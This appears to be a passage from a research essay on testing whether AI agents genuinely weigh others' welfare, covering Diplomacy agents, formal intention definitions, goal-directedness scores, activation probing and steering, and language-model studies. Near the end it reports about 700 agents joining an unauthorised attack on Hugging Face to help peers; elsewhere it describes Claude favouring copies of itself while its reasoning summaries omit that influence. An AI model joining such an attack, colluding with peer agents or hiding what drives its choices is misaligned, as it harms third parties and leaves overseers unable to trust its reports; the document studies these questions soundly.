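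This intervention is difficult to carry out in Diplomacy. The seven players' payoffs add up to 1, so lowering Turkey's payoff raises someone else's. Moving part of Turkey's payoff to Russia would leave Austria's unchanged, but the network's input is the board and recent orders, not a table of payoffs. Researchers would have to find pairs of positions in which supporting Turkey is worth the same to Austria but different amounts to Turkey. The two positions will also differ in other ways, any of which could explain the choice instead, so researchers would need many pairs of different kinds.

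The second intervention requires access to the network. Researchers first train a probe, a simple program that predicts Turkey's prospects from the network's internal activations. If the probe finds that these prospects vary along a direction *d* of length 1, the researchers can remove that component from an activation vector *h*,

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*) · *d*

and see whether Austria's orders change. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the first step is not enough: a successful probe establishes that the information is present, not that the model uses it. If the Diplomacy policy shares layers with the value network, a probe will probably find Turkey's prospects there whatever Austria's orders depend on.

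Even a change in the orders would not show that Austria gives weight to Turkey's welfare. A selfish Austria also needs information about whether Turkey can hold off Italy, so removing that information could change its play. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the representation of Turkey's prospects while holding the representation of Austria's own prospects constant. They should also remove random directions for comparison, because almost any damage to a network can change its output.

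Researchers can retrain agents to test what in training produced the policy. If the agent's reward included its partner's payoff, they can remove that term, train new agents, and compare them with the old ones. They need several runs of each kind, since two agents with the same reward can end up with different policies. They also have to control for the size of the reward, because rescaling alone changed the behaviour of selfish agents in Commons Harvest. The Diplomacy network's reward has no such term, but researchers could omit the imitation stage and see whether the support disappears. If it did, that would be evidence that the support was a habit.

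The table shows what to expect from four idealised helpers. In the last column, the researchers repeat the training with only the other party's reward removed.

| Source of the help | Other's payoff changes visibly | Representation of other's prospects changes | Retraining without other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern learned from the other's reward | Help changes | Help changes | Help disappears |
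| A cue learned from the other's reward | No effect | No effect | Help disappears |
| The agent's own return | No effect | Help may change | Help remains |
| A habit from imitation | No effect | No effect | Help remains |

No single column separates all four. Real agents may also combine these sources, in which case help might only become less frequent.

### Intention as a counterfactual

Formal definitions of intention use similar changes but apply them to an agent's utility in a causal model. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have acted differently if the action had not affected that outcome.

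To make this exact, they compare action *a* with a reference set of other actions. The agent intends to affect a set of variables *O* if

EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a*′, with *O* as it would be under *a*)

where EU is the agent's expected utility by its own beliefs and the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ in the reference set. In other words, once the agent gets those results anyway, some other action is at least as good. The set must also be minimal, so that no smaller set would satisfy the condition. Every variable in such a set is one that the agent intends to affect.

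The table applies the definition to a selfish North and a kind North. North can either support, with an expected utility vector of (3, 5.5), or hold, with a vector of (2, 0.5).

| | Utility to selfish North | Utility to kind North |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 3 | 8.5 |
| Hold | 2 | 2.5 |
| Hold, but South gets what support would give it | 2 | 7.5 |
| Hold, but North gets what support would give it | 3 | 3.5 |
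| Hold, but both get what support would give them | 3 | 8.5 |

Selfish North has no reason to support South once its own payoff is secure, so it intends to affect only that payoff, and South's gain is a side effect. Kind North keeps preferring to support South until both payoffs are secure, so it intends to affect both. Their intentions differ under the definition, even though they have the same expected utility vector and make the same choice.

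Ward and colleagues use the same test but ask which outcomes the agent intends, and in which circumstances. When South waits, the two countries' payoffs add up to 4 whether North supports or holds, so kind North has a reason to prefer support only when South advances. By their definition, kind North therefore intends South's payoff of 6 when South advances, but not South's payoff of 4 when South waits.

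This refinement fixes a problem in the earlier account. Once Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have identified the variables that an agent intends to affect, they take the intended outcome to be the best one that the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a program that recommends videos and earns reward for viewing time. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the program, but the program can't influence whether this happens. The older definition implies that the program intends this result and not the ordinary viewing that its recommendations cause, while the newer definition implies the reverse.

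Both definitions still depend on choices made by the person applying them, including which alternative actions to consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is another job at the same pay that would please his parents. Changing the alternative can likewise change the intention given to explain Austria's orders.

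The choice of variables matters just as much. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one person will stop it before it kills five. If the model has separate variables for hitting the person and for the person's death, the agent intends the hit but not the death, whereas a single variable for both would make the death intended too. Austria's support raises the same difficulty. If Turkey's fleet entering Constantinople and Turkey's chance of winning are separate variables, a selfish Austria can intend the fleet's move, as a way to block Italy, without intending to help Turkey win. Austria would also intend Turkey's success if the model combined the two.

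An agent can also intend to benefit another without giving that benefit any weight for its own sake. Ward and colleagues count every necessary step in a plan as intended, so a robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans. Likewise, if Austria needs a strong Turkey to contain Italy, it intends to strengthen Turkey even if it gives Turkey's welfare zero weight. The distinction also matters when assigning credit. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assign no praise for an outcome the agent didn't intend, but even an intended benefit may be only a means to something else.

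### Inferring intention from behaviour

These definitions assume that someone knows the agent's beliefs and utility. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If Austria would send its army elsewhere once Turkey was guaranteed to keep Constantinople, then Austria counts as having intended Turkey to keep the city.

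Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with the definition based on utility if two conditions hold. The agent must choose optimally after every intervention, and it must change its policy only when the new one is strictly better. Few trained networks are likely to meet the first condition. In CoinRun, the agent that ran to the end of the level carried on when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues add that they tested the coin only on its own, so strictly the result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

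The lamp machine exposes a weakness in the behavioural test. If the experimenter guarantees the partner's meal but keeps the lamp lit, the machine continues to press, and the test correctly shows no intention to feed the partner. But if guaranteeing the meal also switches off the lamp, the machine stops, and the test can't distinguish it from a machine that cared about feeding the partner. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may attribute intentions to any system that adapts to an intervention, and they found a related ambiguity when they applied it to GPT-4.

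### Comparing candidate goals

A less demanding approach tests how well different goals predict an agent's choices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The score follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system does.

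For a candidate utility, the method considers policies that range from random to optimal and finds the one that best predicts the agent. The score is the improvement over random guessing. For a single decision among *n* actions, it is

MEG = max E[ log π_β(action) − log(1/*n*) ]

where the maximum is over β, which sets how consistently the predicted agent follows the utility, and E is an average over the real agent's choices. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, and random guessing has −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69.

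This lets us compare explanations of North's behaviour. Suppose that the five chances of an advance used earlier to bracket North's weight are equally common, and that North again holds at 0 and 0.10 but supports South at 0.25, 0.40 and 0.50.

| Candidate utility | MEG |
|---|---|
| North's payoff | 0.07 |
| South's payoff | 0.08 |
| North's payoff plus half of South's | 0.69 |

The mixture of the two payoffs predicts every choice, while either payoff alone does little better than guessing. However, every weight between 0.33 and 0.67 predicts the choices equally well, as does a utility that rewards North for supporting South whenever the chance is at least 0.25. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy appears perfectly goal-directed if the candidate utility can refer to the agent's own actions. Researchers can exclude such utilities, but to do so they must decide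 in advance what sort of goal to look for.

The score is also the same for a policy that maximises a utility and one that minimises it, since both are equally predictable. A consistent enemy of Turkey could therefore score as highly on Turkey's utility as a consistent friend, but the sign of β distinguishes the two.

Success at an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent was pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents on a grid with a cliff and enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four. Optimal agents then scored lower on goal-directedness toward the true reward, because more policies would have done well on it. Similarly, if most sensible Austrian orders happen to help Turkey, an order that helps Turkey is only weak evidence that Austria is aiming to help.

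MEG can't distinguish an agent that follows a lamp from one that responds to hunger as long as lamp and hunger coincide, because it measures prediction only in the situations the agent meets. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from those that correlate with them. They also warn that calculating MEG may be intractable in large environments, which would be a serious obstacle in Diplomacy.

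Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and argue that no objective measure is possible. A mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and the same behaviour can fit all three. Austria's goal could similarly be to help Turkey, to help any opponent of Italy, or to keep Italy out of one province.

They argue that a second agent adds to the difficulty, because MEG's underlying model treats everything except the agent as a random environment. In their example, two mice compete for cheese and one sees the other move away from it. The first mouse has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may be making similar guesses about it. A full model of these guesses quickly becomes too large to compute, while a simpler one requires assuming in advance how the mice reason about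 each other.

Their objection is convincing against any claim to have found *the* goal of an agent without assumptions, but it doesn't make all candidate goals equal. Selfish North and kind North act differently when South advances only one time in four, however an observer describes their goals.

### Looking inside the network

According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent's behaviour could in principle identify its goal, but only under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments, and the agent must maximise its utility and generalise perfectly. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for language model agents, so the study also probes their internal states for information about goals.

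In early 2025, researchers still rarely inspected the internal calculations of networks trained together by reinforcement learning. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) call such work "anecdotal" in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Most of the existing work they describe uses other methods, such as Shapley values for each agent's contribution, measures of how much policies differ, and simpler models that imitate a trained policy.

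More direct methods had worked elsewhere. Researchers had used probes to study the chess program AlphaZero, and had steered another agent towards different goals by changing its activations. Poupart and colleagues propose using such techniques to identify teams, decode learned messages or make a group more cooperative, though these are mostly suggestions rather than results. They caution that these methods can create illusions of understanding, and that nobody has a set of known correct explanations to check them against.

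Another approach trains a classifier on the activations of networks that learned from either sparse or frequent feedback, and treats resemblance to the sparse-feedback networks as a sign of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard criticise this too. It also would not show whether Turkey's benefit caused Austria's choice, because a network can be strongly goal-directed without having Turkey's benefit as a goal.

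By September 2026, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* had moved from finding information to removing it in language models that play against each other. In a game with several moves, if researchers alter a network's activations and Austria withdraws its support, Turkey may retaliate, and both will then face positions that never arose in the original game. Measuring the change in a single order would miss these later effects. The study therefore removes the information and lets the agents play on, so that every later decision follows from the altered history. This captures the full effect on the game, but the immediate change in an order is more relevant to explaining why the agent gave it.

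Such a test would be feasible for the Diplomacy network because its designers know exactly what it was rewarded for. A good first target would be the pair suggested earlier for testing human understanding, a selfish network and one whose reward also included part of Turkey's result. If removing the representation of Turkey's prospects while holding Austria's own prospects constant affected only the second network's support, researchers would have some reason to trust the method on a network whose motives they don't know.

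### Explanations that are useful without the cause

Orner and colleagues could reply that their users don't need to know what caused the choice. Someone who takes over Austria's position wants to know what each set of orders will do. Even if the network chose the support out of habit, the strategies that participants favoured after reading the explanations would still be better.

An explanation can also be useful for prediction without naming the cause. Turkey's player may notice that Austria tends to give support when Turkey needs it, and plan accordingly. On Dennett's view, this would even justify speaking of Austria's goals. The lamp machine's partner could likewise rely on its meals for years.

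The prediction fails when the choice would still benefit the other player but its cause is absent. If Austria supports Turkey only to contain Italy, the support will probably end once Italy is beaten, even if Turkey then needs it more than ever. If the network is responding to an Italian fleet, it may not respond to an equally dangerous Russian one. A player can often ignore these possibilities when choosing next turn's orders, but not when deciding whether to leave a border undefended for the rest of the game.

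## Language agents that appear to care about other agents

Language agents are easier to experiment on than the Diplomacy network because their instructions are text. A researcher can change one line, such as the name of the other agent, and rerun the situation. Language agents also write down reasons for their choices.

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) used both kinds of evidence to study how five language models treat other AI agents. All three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Anthropic makes one of the five models, Claude Opus 4.8. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others that may have a welfare, for their own sake and regardless of their usefulness. They leave open whether language models have any welfare. They measured apparent regard, meaning behaviour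 that looks like concern for another's welfare, whatever caused it.

### Five models in seven settings

In every setting, one model (the responder) has a chance to help or protect another (the recipient).

- As a manager, the responder supervises an agent whose code attracts insults from an automated reviewer, and it may comfort that agent.
- As a coworker, it holds a scarce resource that the recipient also needs. This role has three settings: a queue for computing time, a pool of capacity for running software tests, and a purchasing budget.
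- As a peer, it shares a chat channel with an agent that is failing at a difficult proof.
- As a monitor, it reads a conversation in which one agent abuses another, and it may intervene.
- As a researcher, it builds an experiment that could be bad for the model under study, such as an impossible task. It may object or add protections, for example a way for the model to quit.

Claude showed apparent regard 38 per cent of the time on average across nine measures, and the other models 27 to 32 per cent. The table shows the percentages for the seven measures from outside the researcher setting.

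| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts the insulted agent | 69 | 16 | 45 | 1 | 34 |
| Share of own jobs given up in the queue | 19 | 23 | 16 | 34 | 18 |
| Gives test capacity | 36 | 95 | 86 | 88 | 98 |
| Gives money from its budget | 26 | 3 | 8 | 19 | 4 |
| Comforts or praises the struggling peer | 15 | 5 | 22 | 0 | 30 |
| Offers to help the struggling peer | 3 | 3 | 29 | 0 | 12 |
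| Intervenes against abuse | 68 | 24 | 62 | 97 | 56 |
| Average of these seven | 34 | 24 | 38 | 34 | 36 |

Claude is level with Grok on these seven measures and behind Gemini and Kimi. Its overall lead comes from the researcher setting, where it voiced the most concern and added the most protections, while Gemini did almost nothing. Giving that setting less weight would change the ranking.

Some of the entries also have explanations unrelated to regard. Grok's zeros with the struggling peer come from a technical failure. It got stuck posting "idle" and sent the peer 23 words in 100 sessions. When managers comforted their agents, they also told them to ignore the insults in 91 per cent of sessions, perhaps to keep the work moving. Managers reported the reviewer's conduct in only 4 per cent of sessions, although the code was still accepted in all of those sessions.

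### Sharing a queue and a budget

It is easiest to see who gains and who loses in the coworker settings. In the first, two agents share a cluster with two graphics processors for a fixed period. The responder has six jobs of about 18 minutes each, which fill the whole period. The recipient has six jobs of about 3 minutes each and can't finish any of them unless the responder gives up a place. Neither agent is instructed to share or to compete.

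Cancelling one of the responder's long jobs frees roughly enough time for all six of the recipient's short ones. If every job is equally valuable, the cost-benefit test implies that a responder that cancels one job gives the recipient a weight above 1/6. On average, responders gave up 1.3 of their six jobs, and Grok gave up 2. Cancelling a second job loses the responder as much as cancelling the first but helps the recipient far less. Cassel and colleagues scored the responder's loss, not the recipient's gain, so a responder that cancels two jobs still scores higher than a responder that cancels one.

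Recipients also differed in how often they asked for computing time. Grok asked in only 23 per cent of its sessions as recipient, compared with at least 86 per cent for the other models, and responders gave up fewer than half as many jobs for it. This doesn't show that responders cared less about Grok, since an agent can't easily respond to a need it hasn't been told about.

In the procurement setting, two agents buy supplies for one department. The responder has $12,382 and a list of six items that cost $12,245 in total. The recipient has no money and a list of eight items that cost $1,987 in total. If the responder transfers $1,987, it can still buy everything on its own list except the desk chairs, which cost $1,875.

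The weight that this transfer implies depends on the unit. If we count items, the responder loses one and the recipient gains eight, so the weight is above 0.13. If we count the value of the supplies, the responder loses $1,875 and the recipient gains $1,987, so the weight is above 0.94.

The department, a third party, also benefits from the transfer, getting 13 items worth $12,357 instead of 6 items worth $12,245. An agent that cares only about the department, and not about the other agent, should therefore make the transfer. In one session, Claude reasoned in favour of "departmental welfare rather than desk-level selfishness". Conversely, an agent that keeps the money may just be following its instructions to complete its own purchasing task.

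In the test-capacity setting, the responder can similarly give up two of its six batches of tests so that the recipient can run all twelve of its own. Doing so implies a weight above 1/6 on the recipient. GPT-5.5 helped the recipient in 95 per cent of these sessions but in only 3 per cent of the procurement sessions, where helping requires a slightly lower weight if one counts items. Claude was the least generous model with test capacity and the most generous with money. A fixed concern for other agents would not produce these reversals by itself, so something else about the settings must matter a great deal.

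### Changing the name

In the procurement sessions, Claude gave money to other copies of Claude 45 per cent of the time and to the other four models 21 per cent of the time. The recipient's name or the way it asked might explain the difference, so Cassel and colleagues varied the two separately. The responder was always Claude. The recipient was either Claude or GPT-5.5, and the responder saw one of those two names, whichever model the recipient actually was. Each combination had 80 sessions.

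| Recipient | Name shown to the responder | Claude gave money |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 51% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 26% |

Overall, Claude gave to recipients that shared its name in 55 per cent of sessions and to recipients named GPT-5.5 in 21 per cent. The recipient's actual model made no significant difference. The name is therefore a cause of the giving, in the same sense as the order of the list was for list-reading North. The money would have bought the recipient and the department the same supplies under either name.

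Claude made 88 gifts in the 160 sessions with its own name and 33 in the 160 sessions with the name GPT-5.5. If those rates are representative, at least 55 of the 88 gifts would not have happened under the other name.

But the experiment doesn't show why the name matters. Claude might give more weight to the welfare of its own kind, or it might trust a copy of itself to spend the money well. It might also regard the copy as itself, in which case the gift would be closer to self-interest than altruism. In one session with test capacity, its reasoning began "Since both parties are effectively me". A difference in expected ability is a less likely explanation, because Claude rated both models at about 75 out of 100.

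The experiment also doesn't show that the recipient's gain is irrelevant, because that gain was the same under both names. The first of the three intervention tests would change it. For example, Claude could be told that someone has already bought the recipient's supplies, which would make the transfer useless. If Claude then stopped giving, the researchers could place the two agents in separate companies to find out whether it had been giving to benefit the department. They could also replace the recipient with an unattended order form. If Claude paid for the form's supplies just as often, concern for another agent wouldn't be needed to explain its gifts.

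Responders did not generally favour recipients running the same model. Across all five models in the procurement setting, they gave to same-model recipients 13.5 per cent of the time and to others 11.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Grok responders never gave money to Grok recipients.

### Distress, cost, role and size

Cassel and colleagues also tested how Claude responds to expressed distress. In the test, Claude has about 12 minutes left, just enough to finish its own task, when an agent working on a proof sends it a message. Claude can reply or continue with its own work. The researchers used five versions of the message, with 150 decisions for each.

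| Version | What the message conveys | Claude replied |
|---|---|---|
| None | Steady progress | 1% |
| Mild | Slower than hoped, but there is a path | 0% |
| Moderate | Not clicking after a long while; regrouping | 1% |
| High | Stuck for hours, frustrated, may not finish | 95% |
| Extreme | Completely stuck, exhausted and demoralised | 100% |

The wording clearly caused the replies, but the distress it expressed may not have been the reason. Cassel and colleagues intended to vary only the expressed feelings, yet the last two versions also reveal that the agent has been stuck for hours and may not finish. A separate language model rated the distress at 2 out of 3 in both the moderate and high versions, although Claude's reply rate rose from 1 to 95 per cent between them. Claude may therefore have responded to the need for help. Testing a calm message, such as "I've been stuck for hours and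 can't finish this alone", would separate the effect of needing help from the effect of distress.

In the monitor setting, they varied how many other conversations Claude was told would go unreviewed if it intervened. In three of the six test conversations, Claude always intervened when that number was no more than one, but the rate fell to 48 per cent at 30 and 18 per cent at 200. In the other three, Claude intervened at least 80 per cent of the time at every number tested.

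The stated downside therefore affects Claude's choice, as it would if Claude were weighing the abused agent's welfare against something else. But the downside affects Claude's other work as a monitor, not its own interests, and the instructions ask it to keep each conversation healthy and productive. A monitor that gave agents' welfare no weight would face the same trade-off between handling one conversation thoroughly and reviewing the rest.

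Claude's job description had an even larger effect. In the test-capacity setting, Claude almost always gave some capacity away when its instructions made it responsible for allocating capacity to everyone, but almost never when they made it responsible only for its own service. The assigned role therefore affected Claude's decisions, much as the assigned personalities affected agents' decisions in Communicate Out of Prison.

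The most suggestive variation comes from the researcher setting, where Claude received requests for the same experiments on 66 openly available models with different numbers of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Claude voiced more concern about larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between size and concern. Taking the models' ability into account did not improve the prediction. Size shouldn't matter if Claude just disliked anything that sounded harmful. In one case, it reasoned that a small model was unlikely to suffer in a morally significant way, as we would expect if it cared about the models' welfare.

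However, Claude may also have learned which objections people find reasonable. When a user asked it to make a false promise to a very small model, it decided to build the program "without being preachy about it". An agent that wanted to avoid looking foolish would also object less on behalf of small models.

Cassel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strong evidence that concern for the recipient's welfare caused any of this behaviour. Other possible causes they give include an aversion to distressed-sounding text, human norms, general helpfulness and a sense of collective identity. Several of these could operate together, and most would produce the same responses to distress and cost.

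### Cooperation between similar agents

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied a reason to cooperate that doesn't require caring about the other agent. They mainly used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
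| Player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told each of nine language models to maximise its own points, and said that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. They collected ten answers from each model at each percentage.

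Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of cases at 80 per cent similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher levels.

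Many of the models treated the similarity *s* as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice. If the other agent otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2*s* on average and defecting earns 1, so the advantage of cooperating is

2*s* − 1

This is positive when *s* is above 0.5. The reasoning is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. It is valid under evidential decision theory, because one's own choice is evidence of what a similar agent will do. It is invalid under causal decision theory, because defecting still earns one point more whatever the other player chooses.

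A player with a welfare weight *w* gets almost the same formula. Cooperating costs one point and gives the other player two, so its advantage is

2*w* − 1

In this game, a selfish agent that expects the other to copy it 60 per cent of the time therefore makes the same choice as an agent that expects no copying but has a welfare weight of 0.6. Making cooperation more valuable doesn't distinguish the two agents either. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit to the other player, the similarity needed for cooperation fell in theory to 20 or 10 per cent, and the welfare weight needed fell to 0.2 or 0.1. Three of the models began to cooperate reliably at similarities of 10 to 30 per cent.

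The models' written reasoning supports the selfish explanation. Another language model sorted this reasoning into 17 types of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model. Superrationality, the argument that similar players will reach the same decision, became more common as similarity rose and appeared in up to 96 per cent of answers. Maximising the total payoff rarely appeared. But the instructions told the models to maximise their own points, so these results don't show what the models would do without that instruction.

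A game in which the other agent makes no choice would better distinguish the two explanations. The procurement setting comes close, because the recipient cannot give anything back. A selfish agent there cannot justify transferring money simply by arguing that the other player will probably copy its choice, but it might still favour a rule of sharing if it considered that it could have been the recipient.

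The cooperation also depended on things that should not matter to either kind of agent. Some of the models received similarity scores that supposedly came from sequences of coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to these scores too. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised them as meaningless, but when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated in about 25 per cent of cases and Gemma in about 67 per cent. When the prompt expressed the same information as a difference, Claude stopped cooperating, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. The word "similar" evidently affects the models beyond the probability it conveys.

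### Why stated reasons may be incomplete

In the procurement setting, when Claude gave money to agents with its own name, it usually said that this was the best use of the money. When it withheld money from agents with another name, it usually cited its own task. Both reasons apply equally under either name, so they can't explain why Claude gave to one and not the other. Claude never cited the recipient's identity as a reason in its visible messages in the original procurement sessions.

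Claude's private reasoning was more informative, though Cassel and colleagues could see only summaries of it. In another 40 procurement sessions between two copies of Claude, the summaries mentioned identity in 20 and presented it as an influence on the decision in 10. Claude gave money in 26 of these sessions, so the summaries cited identity for at most 38 per cent of the gifts. The experiment with swapped names suggests that at least 63 per cent of gifts depended on identity. The two groups of sessions are separate and fairly small, but the gap is wide enough to indicate that the summaries often left out an influence on the decision.

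The summariser may have dropped the missing reasons, or the name may have affected the decision without appearing in the reasoning, so their absence is not necessarily evidence of concealment. Another copy of Claude judged which summaries cited identity as an influence, and its count varied from 8 to 11 when the researchers repeated the judging.

Cassel and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and *Value Leakage* (2026) as evidence that a model's written reasoning does not always reliably show what drives it. *Value Leakage* found that models favour certain names and developers, often without mentioning this in their reasoning or answers.

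Models can also cite reasons that have no detectable effect. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played a variant of Diplomacy set in ancient China. Before each round, one player received a randomly drawn passage from the I Ching, a Chinese book of divination, and had to interpret it. The player referred to the passage in 77 per cent of its orders, but the passage's theme did not predict what it ordered. This evidence is weak because there were only ten such games, and in six of them the player received only the passage's number and diagram.

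The similarity experiments are also a reason to be cautious about a model's explanations of its choices. At a similarity of 80 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes argued that both players would reason alike and so both defect, and sometimes that both would reason alike and so it should cooperate. Because both explanations share that premise, it can't account for the different choices. The other steps in the reasoning might, or the model might have been inclined towards one answer and written an argument to match.

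Researchers can classify how an agent plays instead of relying on the reasons it gives. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained programs to recognise standard strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, such as tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. They then used the programs to classify language models' moves and called the result "behavioural intention". They state that such behaviour reflects no genuine intentions, so the term describes a pattern of play and not a motive. The models sometimes played differently in English and Vietnamese. Translating the rules doesn't change either player's payoff, so these differences can't come from regard for the other player's gains.

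### Steering a model towards altruism

A more direct approach is to change the model's internal calculations. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) does this with Qwen 2.5-7B, a fairly small language model.

1. They had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas, with some instructions encouraging altruism and others discouraging it.
2. They recorded the model's activations for each answer, which are the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, and averaged them over the answer.
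3. They kept the pairs in which another language model rated one answer as altruistic and the other as not.
4. They subtracted the activations for the second kind of answer from those for the first and averaged the differences. The result is a direction *x*.
5. While the model played a game, they added a multiple of this direction to its activations *a* at layer 20 of 28,

*a*′ = *a* + *β* · *x*

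where *β* here sets the strength and sign of the change. The text of the game stayed the same.

In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and $55 with *β* at 3. Steering also changed its explanations. When *β* went from −3 to 3, uses of the word "utility" fell from 1.5 per answer to almost none, and uses of "kind" rose from none to 1.1.

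The model's words and actions didn't always change together. In a game about compensating someone for an earlier loss, the strongest steering tripled the rating for altruism but raised the payment by only half. When Sun and Zhang steered the model towards forgiveness, its answers in several games sounded more forgiving while its choices became less so. In one, it wrote about rebuilding trust but sent a cautious sum of about $30 to a player who had betrayed it. A researcher who relied on the explanations would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect of the steering.

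The experiment shows that adding this direction is enough to make the model more generous in several games, but not that the model uses the same direction when it gives $15 without steering. Researchers could test that by removing the direction from an ordinary run and checking whether the model still gives money. Steering the other way is a rougher test, and it gave no clear answer. Values of *β* down to −2 made the model only slightly more selfish, and stronger negative steering made it offer more.

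Even a necessary direction might not represent the other player's welfare. It comes from answers that emphasise helping people, so it could represent kind language, a norm of fairness or the role of a generous person. The amounts given don't distinguish between these possibilities. In the Dictator Game, each dollar given away costs the agent a dollar and benefits the recipient by a dollar, so an agent with a constant welfare weight should give nothing if the weight is below 1 and everything if it is above 1. An average of $55 could come from a mixture of giving nothing and giving everything, but it is also close to an even split.

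A better test would steer the model and then vary what the gift does for the recipient. If the steered model gave as much when the recipient could not keep the money as when the gift tripled in value, the direction would make it give more without making it take the recipient's gain into account. Repeating the experiments with random directions of the same length, and with other models, would also help.

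Sun and Zhang found a partly separate direction for what the model expects of others. Steering along it changed the model's predictions of another player's generosity more than steering along the first direction did. This could help distinguish an agent that cooperates out of concern from one that cooperates because it expects cooperation in return. Researchers could change only the expectation and see whether the cooperation also changes.

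### Why agents helped in the Hugging Face attack

The same uncertainty arose outside these experiments in July 2026, when roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that agents joined from "a general inclination to help their peers", as quoted by Cassel and colleagues. Some also risked their own task scores to test techniques that could benefit the others.

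Cassel and colleagues describe several competing explanations. The agents may have been altruistic, or they may have regarded the whole group as themselves. *Self-Sacrifice in an AI Agent Swarm Is Individually Rational* (King, 2026) instead attributes the sacrifices to a form of commitment that serves each agent's own interest. A fourth explanation is that training in groups reinforced the habit of helping.

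A small calculation shows how the third could work. If one of ten agents has to take a risk that costs it 10 points and gives each of the others 3, the group gains 17 points. Before the agents know who will take the risk, each can expect to gain 1.7 points from a rule that whoever is chosen must do it. A selfish agent could therefore favour the rule, and then follow it at a loss if chosen.

METR's phrase describes how the agents tended to behave and is compatible with all four explanations. New experiments in a secure environment could test some of them. If agents helped copies of themselves but not equally useful agents with another name, shared identity would become a more plausible explanation. If agents that had trained alone never made such sacrifices, the behaviour would likely come from training in groups, though that training could have taught the agents either a habit or a concern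 for their peers.
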